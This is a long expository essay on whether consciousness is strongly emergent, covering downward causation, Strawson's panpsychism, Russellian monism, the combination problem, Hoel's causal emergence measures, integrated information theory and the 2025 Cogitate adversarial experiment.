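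Some emergentists appeal instead to the experience of acting. Ann feels the pain and feels herself pull away because of it. But she would presumably feel just the same if N caused both the pain and the movement, so we can't tell from her experience whether the pain caused the movement.

The cosmologist George Ellis thinks downward causation is common throughout biology. According to Closer to Truth's *Ellis's Strong Emergence and Top-Down Causation*, he holds that physics alone is not causally complete, but that nothing in a living body violates a physical law. He argues that the same laws have different results in a rock and in a brain because the higher levels of organisation set the conditions under which the laws operate.

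For example, pushing a piston into a cylinder heats the gas, so the movement of a large object changes the speeds of the molecules inside. But the piston is made of atoms, and the laws for atoms cover its collisions with the gas. An organised context like this makes a difference without leaving any gap in the physical causes, because the context is physical. Unless Ellis means that something in the context goes beyond the arrangement of physical parts, he has described weak emergence, and his examples don't support the view that pain is irreducible.

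### Consciousness and quantum measurement

Chalmers thought quantum mechanics was the most likely place to find emergent behaviour, if it exists anywhere. Between measurements, a quantum system evolves smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation and can be in a combination of several possible states. In some interpretations, a measurement makes it collapse into one of them. The theory doesn't define "measurement", and the collapse follows a different rule from the Schrödinger equation. If only certain large-scale arrangements count as measurements, the rule for collapse is already an emergent law, under which the state of a whole affects its parts.

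Some physicists and philosophers have proposed that consciousness causes the collapse of the quantum wave function, and the physicist Henry Stapp has argued that the mind fills causal gaps that physics leaves open. Chalmers took the collapse proposal seriously because it would give consciousness a causal role without contradicting what physicists have already confirmed. Physicists could in principle test such a theory by checking whether a system stops behaving like a combination of states once it becomes conscious.

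But this would not give Ann's pain the effect she thinks it has. In standard quantum mechanics, the state of the system before the collapse already fixes the probabilities of the outcomes. If consciousness only triggers the collapse, Ann's pain may help give her hand a definite position, but it does not make her hand more likely to leave the stove. To do that, the painfulness would have to change the probabilities, which would conflict with standard quantum mechanics. Some interpretations have no collapse, so consciousness would have no such role in them.

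### What physics leaves room for

The physicist Sean Carroll doubts that the idea of irreducible novelty is clear. In *Downward Causation*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, he wrote that emergentists insist on "truly novel" behaviour at higher levels. If this means behaviour that nobody would have guessed by thinking about the parts, most reductionists agree that it exists. Carroll was not sure what it would mean for behaviour to be novel in the stronger sense of being independent of what the parts do.

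One clear way for emergent consciousness to cause something, based on Chalmers's notion of emergent behaviour, is for particles in certain arrangements to depart from the laws they obey elsewhere. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), Carroll argued that we have very good reason to doubt that this happens. Brains consist of electrons and atomic nuclei, and physicists have a detailed theory of how these behave at everyday energies, which combines quantum field theory with a description of gravity. If a pain moved a hand in a way the theory doesn't predict, physicists would have to add a new force or change the equations.

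Experiments leave little room for a new force that would matter in a brain. In quantum field theory, forces come with particles, and a particle that pushes noticeably on electrons should also appear when physicists smash electrons or other ordinary particles together. They have found none that would matter in a brain. A particle too heavy for them to have made would produce a force with a range shorter than the width of an atomic nucleus. Very light particles could carry a force farther, but experiments with delicate pendulums have found no additional force as strong as gravity at separations of more than about a twentieth of a millimetre. Gravity is tiny compared with the electrical forces that open and close the channels through which nerve cells signal. The electrical repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times as strong as their gravitational attraction.

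An emergentist can answer that the new law need not involve a force that exists everywhere. It might apply only to matter organised like a brain, which physicists have not tested in particle accelerators, and no experiment directly rules this out. But in the present theory, an electron responds only to the fields where it is, and the new law would make it respond to the organisation of billions of cells, most of them far away. Carroll challenges anyone who believes this to say how the equations should change. Nobody has worked out an answer for pain, so the best reason to believe in such a law is still the difficulty of explaining experience, not any observed behaviour of nerve cells.

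Carroll's objection does not apply to an emergent quality that has no effects. Physicists could be right about every particle, and Chalmers could still be right that basic laws link brain states to experience. The objection only requires emergentists either to revise physics or to accept Kim's conclusion that the feel of pain causes nothing.

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), Carroll and Achyuth Parola classified types of emergence by how the states of systems change over time, not by whether anyone finds them surprising. In ordinary cases, a description of the parts determines a description of the whole. We can work out what the parts will do and then describe the whole, or describe the whole first and apply its own simpler laws, and we get the same answer. Strong emergence would add something that the description of the parts does not supply.

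Recent reviews by other researchers with a background in physics mostly concern the ordinary type of emergence. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Rizi (2025) says emergence occurs where we can ignore most of the detail about the parts and still make predictions. His simplest example is temperature, where we can average over the motion of an enormous number of molecules. Below about 450°C, we can also describe a fridge magnet by the overall direction of its electrons' spins. He thinks life, mind and society are puzzling because of their greater complexity, which comes partly from storing information about their past, and not because they conflict with physicalism.

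This suits memory and decision-making. For pain, we would need a way to get from a description of nerve cells to the feeling, as we get from molecules to temperature by averaging. We can match brain activity to a patient's rating of her pain as seven out of ten, but the rating is behavior, and Rizi gives no method for getting from the activity to what she feels.

The physicist Ross McKenzie uses a broader definition in *Emergence: From Physics to Biology, Sociology, and Computer Science* (2025), where a property is emergent if the whole has it and the individual parts do not. The shininess of gold is emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny. He lists irreducibility among the characteristics that people have associated with emergence, but says nobody has established that it is necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. By his definition, consciousness is emergent if single nerve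 cells aren't conscious. Strong reductionists, weak reductionists and Chalmers could all agree with that, so it does little to settle whether reduction can explain consciousness.

### A brute fact

Strong emergence still has defenders outside academic philosophy. In *Brain-Dependent Dualism* (*Skeptic*, September 2026), Gary Whittenberger replies to Shermer's claim that the hard problem is insoluble. He holds that there is one substance, the physical, and two kinds of process, neuronal and mental. When enough neurons are connected in the right way, they produce consciousness. As for how anything physical could do this, he writes that "it is a brute fact" and that it could not have been otherwise.

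This is Alexander's natural piety in modern language. Whittenberger accepts it because explanation has to end somewhere, and he compares it to saying that the universe just exists. But Smart and Levine objected to just this kind of brute fact about large numbers of neurons. Galen Strawson objects that emergence of this kind would be unintelligible, and he draws a panpsychist conclusion. Whittenberger also says that consciousness had to arise from such wiring, but he gives no argument for this. A weak reductionist who says that pain had to accompany N at least has a reason, which is that pain and N are the same thing.

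He explicitly rejects that reason, holding that the brain "produces" experience and is not the same as experience. So Kim's argument applies to him, and he does not say whether the mental process ever affects the neurons that produce it.

Whittenberger hopes to get better evidence from an imagined "brainscope", billions of tiny robots that would attach to neurons and send a signal whenever one fires. He expects it to show which patterns of activity go with which experiences, but such patterns would fit weak reductionism as well as his own view. If the device also recorded everything that physically affects each neuron, researchers could check whether neurons ever fire in a way that their physical surroundings don't explain. If they did so whenever people were in pain, there would at last be evidence that pain is an additional cause.

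## Whether experience is basic to matter, 2006 to the present

Panpsychists agree with strong emergentists that nobody can deduce experience from what physicists know about matter, but they think that experience, or a forerunner of it, has always been present in matter. Broad considered this idea in 1925 and saw no advantage in it. In *Realistic Monism* (2006), Galen Strawson argued that physicalists must accept it.

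### Strawson's argument

Strawson took "physical" to cover whatever general kind of thing tables, chairs and experiences are, without assuming that physicists can fully describe that kind of thing. He was happy to say that experience is just neurons firing, but he meant that there is much more to neurons than physicists and physiologists can record. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experience is real, and everything real is physical.
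2. If one thing emerges from another, it depends wholly on that other thing, so something about the other thing must account for it.
3. Liquidity meets this condition. Water molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice, and being liquid is nothing more than this.
4. Experience would not meet it if the basic constituents of matter had no experience at all. From size, mass, charge and motion we get only more facts of the same sort.
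5. So experience would emerge for no reason, which Strawson called "brute" emergence and thought impossible.
6. So at least some of the basic constituents already have experience.

This leaves open the possibility that only some kinds of particle have experience. Strawson thought it very unlikely that nature is divided in this way at its most basic level, so he concluded that all matter involves experience. He did not think stones or tables feel anything, since a collection of things that have experience need not have any of its own. He also did not think an electron's experience is like ours.

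### Whether emergence must be intelligible

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Strawson meant that there must be a reason in the nature of the parts, one that God could see even if humans could not.

Strawson compared experience with space to argue that some kinds of emergence are impossible. He thought it absurd that things with no size could make up something that has a size, or that space could arise from something wholly non-spatial. But physicists often treat particles as points, and some suspect that space does arise from something more basic. Strawson answered that if it does, space is a bad comparison for experience, but then the comparison doesn't support his argument either.

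Strawson also said that brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, and that if we allowed it we would have to allow anything, including dross turning into gold. A strong emergentist can reply that experience would appear according to a law, while a miracle breaks one. Accepting one basic law does not commit anyone to others, and we have evidence that experience goes with brains but none that dross turns into gold. Strawson allowed that the basic properties of particles might have no explanation, so he needs a reason why a law about brains must have an explanation. Smart and Levine offered one when they objected to basic laws about huge numbers of nerve cells, but their objection shows that such laws would be strange without showing that they are impossible.

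If a brute law produced experience from matter, Strawson could say that experience depends on the law as well as on matter, which is not emergence as he defined it. But Chalmers accepts that experience depends on an additional law, and concludes that physicalism is false. Strawson's argument is therefore a bigger problem for people who say both that everything is physical and that experience emerges by a brute law than it is for Chalmers.

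Strawson's argument is less damaging to weak reductionists. They hold that pain is a brain process, so they can agree that something about the process accounts for the pain. They can say that our concepts keep us from seeing the connection. Strawson admitted that he was relying on intuition when he claimed that experience "can't" come from the wholly non-experiential, and that he had nothing more to say to anyone who questioned that intuition.

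In the end, he relied on simplicity. We know that some matter involves experience, because we have experiences, and he thought there was no evidence that any matter lacks it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued similarly in 1928. He said that physicists know atoms only through instrument readings, and that our own brains are the one place where we know what lies behind the readings, and there we find consciousness. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that the rest of matter is different and then wonder where thought comes from.

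Eddington was right that physics does not rule out experience being basic to matter. But brains are a tiny and very unusual sample of matter, so they are poor evidence about whether electrons have experience.

### Russellian monism

Russellian monism starts from Eddington's point about instrument readings. It is named after Bertrand Russell, who developed a similar account of physics in 1927. Physicists can tell us that an object with more mass is harder to accelerate and attracts other objects more strongly, which describes what mass does but not what it is. Similarly, someone who knows only the rules of chess knows how a bishop moves, but not whether a particular bishop is made of wood or ivory.

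The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes the view as the combination of three claims:

- Physics describes only the structure of the world and how it changes.
- Something underlies that structure, as a ball's round shape underlies its tendency to roll.
- Whatever underlies it also helps to make up consciousness.

Some philosophers accept that physics describes only what matter does, but deny that matter has any further, hidden nature. Russell complained that on such a view "all the things in the world will merely be each others' washing", because each thing would consist only in its effects on others. Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, considers this position respectable, though he is attracted to the idea of a hidden nature. Russellian monism needs that nature to explain experience.

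If matter has a hidden nature underlying its structure, the zombie argument is much weaker. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of zombie. Both share our physical structure, with every particle behaving as ours do, but only the second kind must also share the hidden nature of our particles. When we imagine a zombie, we imagine only the first kind, since we have no idea what the hidden nature is. So even if such zombies are possible, they show only that structure is not enough for experience, which Russellian monists already believe. These monists can respond in the same way to the case of Mary, whose lessons taught her the structure of the brain but nothing about what underlies it.

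The view also offers a reply to Kim's exclusion argument, which was that the brain state N is enough to move Ann's hand without her pain. According to Russellian monists, physicists describe what N does but not what it is. If N consists of tiny experiences, those experiences do the pushing and pulling that physicists measure. If Ann's pain also consists of them, it moves her hand through them, as one billiard ball moves another through its particles. This requires no new forces or changes to the equations of physics.

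Howell (2014) doubts this, arguing that once we have a complete physical story, including experiences "adds nothing that was needed". Something quite different might have had the same mass and charge, and Ann's hand would still have moved. Coleman and Alter (2018), in *Panpsychism and Russellian Monism*, defend the view against him. One reply is that a cause need not be the only thing that could have produced its effect. If Ann's brother drove her to the hospital, he caused her to get there, even if her sister could have driven her instead.

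This is a good reply to the charge that the hidden natures do nothing, but it is less clear that it gives the painfulness of pain a role. If a pleasant experience could have had the same mass and charge, Ann could have felt pleasure and still pulled her hand away, just as a bishop moves diagonally whether it is wood or ivory. Some Russellian monists, including Hedda Hassel Mørch, answer that an experience cannot be separated from its effects in this way, because anything that felt like pain would have to make a creature tend to avoid it. This is plausible for pain but less so for the smell of ammonia, and even less for whatever an electron might feel.

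Panprotopsychists think that the hidden nature of matter consists of properties that are not experiences themselves but make up experiences when combined in the right way. Strawson objected that this only moves the problem, because something wholly without experience would still have to produce it. Chalmers replies that the arguments against physicalism show a gap between structure and experience, not between experience and everything else. But nobody has a good idea of what the hidden properties would be. One candidate is solidity, which John Locke understood in 1690 as the quality that stops two bodies from occupying the same place. But it seems that Mary could learn all about solidity in her room and still not know what red looks like.

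### A hundred feelings

Both versions have to explain how the hidden natures of particles add up to the experience of a person. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that feelings cannot add up. If a hundred feelings were packed together, he said, each would stay what it was and include no awareness of the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could deduce it from the rest. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence, and said that however intently each man thought of his word, nobody would be thinking the whole sentence.

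Philosophers now call this the combination problem. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, turns James's point into an argument much like the one about zombies:

1. If Ann's experience consists of the experiences of particles, those particles could not have had their experiences, in that arrangement, without Ann having hers.
2. We can conceive of the particles having all their experiences in that arrangement while Ann has none.
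3. What we can conceive of in this way is possible.
4. So Ann's experience does not consist of theirs.

This is awkward for panpsychists, because many of them rejected physicalism by relying on step 3. They do better to question step 2. We don't know what it is like to be an electron, and if we did, we might see why many such experiences must make up a larger one. Physicalists sometimes say something similar about the brain, but Chalmers's argument about structure and function counts against them. It doesn't count against panpsychists, because the facts they say we are missing about electrons are not facts about structure. Still, this only gives us a reason to suspend judgement about step 2 and doesn't explain how experiences combine.

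Chalmers points out that explaining how separate subjects combine into one would not be enough. Particles have only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, so if each property has one hidden nature, there should be only a few basic qualities of experience. Yet people experience a vast range of colours, sounds and smells. Someone who sees a patch as both somewhat red and somewhat white sees pink, but if one person sees red and another sees white, nobody sees pink. Panpsychists could suppose that there are many more basic qualities, but then most of them would make no difference to how particles behave, unless physics is much more complicated than it seems.

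The structure of experience also differs from the physical structure of the brain. If the hidden natures are arranged as the particles are, they ought to combine into something shaped like a brain. But when we look at a meadow, we experience a smooth expanse of green, which is nothing like the layout of billions of cells. The arrangement of our visual experience does match the arrangement of the information that the brain uses in seeing. But many physical processes can carry the same information, and it is hard to see why the natures of particles should combine according to information rather than mass, charge and position. Chalmers considers this one of the strongest arguments against the view.

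### Attempts to combine experiences

Philip Goff has suggested that a special relation might bond the experiences of particles into one, and that this relation might be the hidden nature of distance or of causation. But particles everywhere stand in such relations. If the bond passes from each particle to the next, the whole universe is one subject. If it does not, there is a subject for every bonded pair, and it is hard to see why any subject would be as large as a person.

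William Seager proposes that small subjects merge into a large one and stop existing separately. Similarly, in quantum mechanics, entangled particles have a joint state that does not reduce to a state for each particle. But a person's brain would need a stable, large-scale entangled state, and it seems to have none. The structure of such a state would also be unlike the structure of the person's experience.

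In *Mental Chemistry* (2012), Sam Coleman proposed that the basic constituents of matter have qualities such as redness, but that nobody is aware of these qualities until a system has states that play the right functional role. Because the constituents are not themselves subjects, he does not have to explain how subjects combine. But he explains awareness by what a system does, so people who doubt that functions can explain experience will doubt this account too.

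Others suppose that the universe as a whole has experience and that our own experience derives from it. They then have to explain how one subject divides into many, which seems just as hard. Idealists go further and hold that matter is only how experience appears from outside. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, start from a view of this kind, on which experience never has to emerge from matter, and conclude that an AI can only mimic consciousness. Their conclusion also requires their claim that only living things are subjects.

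Chalmers compares the task to juggling seven balls with both hands tied behind one's back. Even so, he wrote in 2013 that he split his confidence about equally between Russellian monism and dualism, because he thinks dualism has just as much trouble explaining how experience affects the body.

### Whether panpsychism needs strong emergence after all

Panpsychists could stop trying to build a person's experience out of smaller ones and say that a basic law produces a new subject when particles with experience come together in the right way. James had already mentioned this possibility when he said that a hundred feelings might, "by a curious physical law", be a signal for the creation of another. Chalmers calls this view emergent panpsychism. He thinks that several proposed solutions to the combination problem are versions of it, and that integrated information theory, which links consciousness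 to how far a system integrates information, can be read the same way.

A law like this makes the combination problem much easier, but it brings back the exclusion argument. If Ann's pain is additional to the experiences of her particles, those particles are enough to move her hand without it. Russellian monism was meant to explain how pain can act on the body without any change to physics, but that explanation requires her pain to consist of the experiences of particles.

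It is also unclear what emergent panpsychists gain over ordinary strong emergentists. Both need basic laws about when a person's experience appears, and panpsychists must also suppose that every electron has experiences. Their laws, however, link experience to experience, which is less of a leap than linking it to mass and charge. Mørch argues that the emergence of one experience from others could be intelligible. If she can show how, emergent panpsychists would have an advantage. Until then, they still face Broad's complaint that a person's mind would have to emerge from the simpler feelings anyway.

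Strawson wanted to avoid a brute law at this stage. He said that human experience emerges from simpler experience as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid, because like comes from like in both cases. But we understand liquidity because we can see how the movements of molecules add up to it, not just because water and its molecules are the same sort of thing. He admitted that his proposal gives no detailed understanding and offers nothing for scientists to test. By his own standard, something about the experiences of particles must account for Ann's, and no panpsychist has yet said what it is.

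## Measures of emergence and brain experiments, 2004 to the present

Many scientists say that consciousness emerges from the brain, but in the broadest sense of "emerges" this commits them to very little. Some biologists have tried to be more specific by working out which features of a brain produce experience. Other researchers have tried to measure emergence, meaning how far a whole goes beyond its parts.

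### Emergence as ordinary biology

The philosopher John Searle called consciousness a biological feature of the brain and thought that science could explain it even though every experience irreducibly belongs to someone. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, give a similar account in three evolutionary stages.

Living cells appeared about 3.7 billion years ago. Animals with nervous systems and simple brains appeared about 580 million years ago, and Feinberg and Mallatt think such animals only react to things. A roundworm that loses a scent trail, for example, can only search until it happens on the trail again. More complicated brains evolved between about 560 and 520 million years ago, with perhaps 100,000 neurons or more, image-forming eyes, internal maps of the surroundings and many two-way connections. Vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs)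 and cephalopods (such as octopuses) evolved such brains separately, and Feinberg and Mallatt believe these are the conscious animals.

They argue that nothing in this history requires strong emergence. Complex systems have many interacting parts, arranged in levels that affect one another, and conscious brains have these features to a much greater degree. They think people see an explanatory gap because this difference in degree is so large that it looks like a difference in kind.

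Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, asks separately why an experience belongs to one individual and why it feels the way it does. He answers that an experience belongs to one animal because it is a process in that animal's living body, and that red feels different from the sound of a trumpet because the two experiences involve different nerve cells.

Neither answer explains why brain activity is accompanied by feeling. Digestion also happens in one animal's body, and nobody else can digest Ann's lunch, so the point about bodies explains whose feeling it is, but not why there is a feeling at all. Differences between nerve cells may explain why two experiences differ, but only if we already know why the activity of those cells feels like anything. The same differences would fit equally well if red and green felt the other way round.

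Feinberg and Mallatt accept that Broad's archangel could not learn the smell of ammonia from physiology. They say this leaves an "experiential gap" between having an experience and describing it, but that the gap does not threaten physicalism. Weak reductionists say much the same. But Feinberg and Mallatt's concession is hard to reconcile with calling consciousness weakly emergent, because the archangel could derive any weakly emergent property. They could reply that the archangel knows that ammonia has a smell and lacks only the experience of smelling it. But Broad's archangel could not even tell that there would be a smell, and the three stages do not give him a way to work it out.

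The biological claims are easier to test. Feinberg describes a comparison of brain recordings from people and other animals. Researchers looked for signals that accompany awareness in humans, such as certain fast rhythms, and found them in rats, mice, macaques, dolphins and crows. The evidence from cuttlefish, fruit flies and an electric fish was inconclusive. Such results can show which animals resemble us in ways relevant to consciousness, but only if the researchers chose the right signals.

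Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, complain that most of their colleagues rely on "magical emergence". Researchers match brain activity to what people report, and then assume that the activity somehow produces the experience. Kitchener and Hales propose looking at the brain's electromagnetic fields instead, since everything in the brain above the scale of the atomic nucleus consists of them. They acknowledge that the same is true of the pancreas. They also admit that physics does not explain why any field should come with experience, and they leave that question for later, although it is the one they accuse their colleagues of avoiding.

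### Measuring causes in bits

In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure of emergence that can be calculated for small systems. They call a system causally emergent if a coarse description of it captures stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. Hoel (2016) gives a simple example in *When the map is better than the territory*.

In one example, a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, its next state is equally likely to be any of those three. From D, it stays in D. Hoel uses a quantity called effective information to measure how much the present state determines the next one. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

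1. Put the system into each of its four states equally often. It will then end up in each of the four states equally often, so our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
2. If we know that it started in A, B or C, three equally likely outcomes remain, and our uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If we know that it started in D, there is no uncertainty.
3. On average, the uncertainty that remains when we know the starting state is ¾ × 1.585 + ¼ × 0, or about 1.19 bits.
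4. Knowing the starting state therefore removes 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of uncertainty. This is the effective information.

We can now treat A, B and C as a single state, G. The system then has two states, G and D, and each always leads to itself. If we start it in G and D equally often, our uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, although the description is now less detailed.

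Hoel compares this to sending messages down a noisy line. A sender who used all four states as symbols could send 2 bits at each step, but A, B and C would get mixed up on the way. Using only G and D would halve the rate but prevent mistakes. In his view, describing a system at a higher level corrects errors in the same way, and this gives higher levels a causal role that philosophers such as Kim had struggled to find for them.

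He suggests that neuroscientists could measure effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to find the scale at which the brain works. They could not do this directly, because the calculation requires putting the system into every possible state. Even 300 on-off neurons have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore estimate causal emergence from recordings such as brain scans.

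### Where the extra information comes from

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the gain comes from changing how often the system starts in each state. In the four-state example, a system that starts equally often in A, B, C and D starts in the group G three times out of four, whereas in the coarse description it starts there only half the time.

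If we start the system in G three quarters of the time in both descriptions, the uncertainty about whether it will end in G or D is 0.81 bits. Knowing where it started removes all of that uncertainty, so both descriptions give 0.81 bits. If we start it in G half the time in both descriptions, and divide that half equally among A, B and C, both give 1 bit. Grouping therefore adds no information when the two descriptions use the same starting probabilities. Aaronson pointed out that this must be true in general, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one, and so can predict at least as much.

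Hoel answers that each level of description needs its own starting point. To find out how a light switch affects a bulb, we try it on and off equally often, without asking how many arrangements of atoms count as "on". This is a good account of how people run experiments, but it doesn't show that a description of the atoms leaves anything out.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revised the theory, partly in response to such criticism, and appeared in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). The new version scores a description by how reliably each cause produces its effect and how specific each effect is to its cause. It also assigns causal contributions to several levels at once instead of selecting only one, which suits a brain that seems to work through single neurons, small columns of neurons and whole regions.

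The revised theory finds emergence even when both descriptions start the system in the same way. One version of its score amounts to the effective information divided by the most that a system with that many states could have. The detailed description has 0.81 bits out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.41. With matching starting points, the coarse description also has 0.81 bits, but out of a possible 1, so it scores 0.81. Both descriptions contain the same amount of information about the future, and the coarse one scores higher because its information is divided by a smaller number.

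This result is legitimate because the score measures how dependable the causes are. Putting the system into G always has the same result, while putting it into A does not. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions of the air molecules weren't, because countless other arrangements would have produced it. Like the pigeon that pecks at red things, this example helps to show which cause to mention in an explanation, but temperature is still nothing over and above the molecules.

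Other critics doubt that effective information finds the right groups. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) describe a three-state system in which one state usually stays as it is and another changes to a different state at least half the time. Effective information is highest when these two states are grouped together, though only by 0.0001 of a bit. They compare this to doctors once measuring total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that may affect the heart differently. They also found that the result can depend on the order of the calculation, which should not happen if the groups are a real level of organisation. In another three-state system, grouping states first and then looking two steps ahead joins two of the states, while looking two steps ahead first leaves all three separate.

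According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later versions of the measure also require the coarse state to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. This requirement should rule out some of the odder groupings.

A philosophical objection would remain even if the measure were perfect. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that whenever we change the state of a whole, we also change the states of its parts, so the whole has no causal powers of its own. He thinks Hoel has found a useful way to choose between descriptions, but that nothing in the system changes when we move from one description to another. Hoel accepts much of this. He says the detailed level fixes all the coarser ones, and his theory applies to fully reducible systems.

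### What the parts cannot predict one by one

Other measures compare the whole with its parts taken separately. Imagine two lights that flicker at random, except that they either always match or always differ. Someone who watches only one light can predict nothing, but someone who watches both can predict whether they will match at the next moment.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, call a feature of a system causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no part predicts alone. Whether the two lights match is such a feature. They use the term downward causation when the feature predicts what a particular part will do, and causal decoupling when it predicts only the future of the whole, as in the case of the lights. In a conference summary, Mediano and colleagues report trying the method on Conway's Game of Life and on brain recordings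 from macaques reaching for things.

Downward causation in this sense is a weaker claim than the name suggests. Kim's exclusion argument was about a pain with effects beyond those of all the nerve cells together, but here the effects of the whole are compared with those of each cell separately.

The neuroscientists Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth ask instead whether a large-scale process is independent of its details. It is independent if knowing what its parts are doing does not improve predictions based on its own past. A glider alone on the grid is a simple example. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues (2024) build on this idea but note that even pure noise can pass the test, because nothing helps to predict it.

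### Integrated information

Tononi had already used a measure of this sort in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness he proposed in 2004. He and others have changed its mathematics several times since. Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that the system as a whole must specify more information than its parts do when they are cut off from one another. Φ (phi) measures this.

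Two lamps can show how Φ works in the 2004 version of integrated information theory. Suppose that at each moment each lamp copies what the other was doing a moment before. The pair's four possible states lead to four different next states, so the pair has 2 bits of effective information. Replacing each lamp's signal to the other with random noise cuts the connection between them. Each lamp's next state depended entirely on the other lamp, so the cut removes 1 bit in each direction, and Φ is 2 bits.

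If each lamp copies itself instead, the pair still has 2 bits of effective information, because each state again leads to exactly one next state. But there is no connection between the lamps to cut, so Φ is zero. Tononi would call them two separate systems.

For a larger system, we consider all the ways of dividing it in two and find the division that does the least damage, allowing for the size of the pieces. Φ measures that damage. If Φ is above zero, the system is "irreducible" in Tononi's sense, because every way of dividing it causes some loss. Where systems overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ as conscious.

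Feinberg objects that, under integrated information theory, a single protein, or even a proton with its interacting quarks, might count as slightly conscious. Aaronson argued in 2014 that a simple grid of identical logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. People who find this absurd have a reason to reject the theory, but they have only their intuition to rely on, because nobody can check whether the grid feels anything.

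### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Tononi's theory does not show that consciousness is irreducible in the sense that matters to philosophers, because he uses the word differently. The two lamps that copy each other are irreducible in his sense because what the pair will do cannot be predicted from either lamp alone. But a reductive explanation can include how the parts are arranged. Anyone who knows the rule for each lamp and how the lamps are connected can calculate what the pair will do and its Φ.

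The same is true of the other measures. Hoel calculates effective information from a table showing how likely each detailed state is to lead to each other state. Rosas and colleagues compare what we can predict from the parts separately with what we can predict from a feature of the whole, and we can calculate that feature from the parts. Broad's archangel could do all these calculations, so a high score shows at most weak emergence.

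These measures also could not detect strong emergence if it existed. Suppose Ann's pain moved her hand according to a new law of nature. If researchers made a table of how her brain passes from one state to the next, the table would already include the effect of that law, and they would calculate effective information and Φ from it. A brain that obeyed only the known laws could have the same table and would then get the same scores. To tell the two brains apart, the researchers would have to compare the table with what known physics predicts for those nerve cells, which none of these measures does.

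Defenders of integrated information theory can say that they never meant to derive experience from Φ. Recent versions of the theory hold that an experience is identical with the structure of causes and effects that a system with maximal Φ specifies. This position is similar to weak reductionism, with a mathematical structure in place of C-fibres, and it leaves the same question of why that structure is felt as pain. Tononi replies that we should begin with experience and work towards the brain. But the unity of experience doesn't imply that whatever produces it must be unified in the particular way that Φ measures.

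The measures may be more useful to philosophers who have already chosen a view. Weak reductionists and strong emergentists both struggle to say which creatures feel pain, and a measure such as Φ could help either if good evidence linked it to experience.

### Two theories in the laboratory

Good evidence has been hard to get, because researchers mostly test their own theories. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review in which Yaron and colleagues found that only 15 per cent of the experiments they examined challenged a theory of consciousness and only 7 per cent tested more than one.

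The Cogitate Consortium published the results of an "adversarial collaboration" in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of integrated information theory and of workspace theory (on which a state is conscious when it is available throughout the brain) agreed in advance what each theory predicted. Researchers committed to neither theory then did the experiments.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which appeared on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to press a button for a few particular images and could just look at the others. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs, and with magnetoencephalography, which shows more precisely when it occurs. They also recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

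If integrated information theory is right, activity at the back of the brain should be enough to show what a person is seeing. That activity should last as long as the image does, and areas there should stay synchronised with one another throughout. If workspace theory is right, activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front, should also show what the person is seeing. The prefrontal cortex should respond with a burst of activity when the image appears and another when it disappears, and it should synchronise briefly with visual areas.

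The results matched some predictions of both theories. The researchers could tell from activity at the back of the brain what kind of image people were looking at, and some areas there stayed active for as long as the image was shown. But they did not find the lasting synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted, which was the prediction closest to the theory's central claim about connections.

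The researchers could also tell from the prefrontal cortex what kind of image a person was seeing, and they found some synchronisation between frontal and visual areas. But there was generally no second burst of activity when the image disappeared. Finer details, such as which way a face was turned, showed up poorly in the prefrontal cortex, although people could plainly see them.

The missing synchronisation is not decisive against integrated information theory, because the instruments may have missed the signal. Surgeons place electrodes according to patients' medical needs, not to test a theory. Nobody calculated Φ for a participant's brain, because a brain is far too large for the calculation. The prediction about the back of the brain relied on the belief that its wiring gives a high Φ, so the theory's supporters could give up that belief and keep the theory. In 2023, after the first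 results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had not tested its core claims.

Workspace theorists could also reply that people hardly notice an image disappearing when they have no reason to care about it, so little would set off a second burst of activity. They would have more trouble explaining why details of the image were missing from the prefrontal recordings, since their theory says that we consciously see what the workspace contains. They might answer that the prefrontal cortex codes these details too finely for the instruments to detect, but they would then need to find evidence of them another way.

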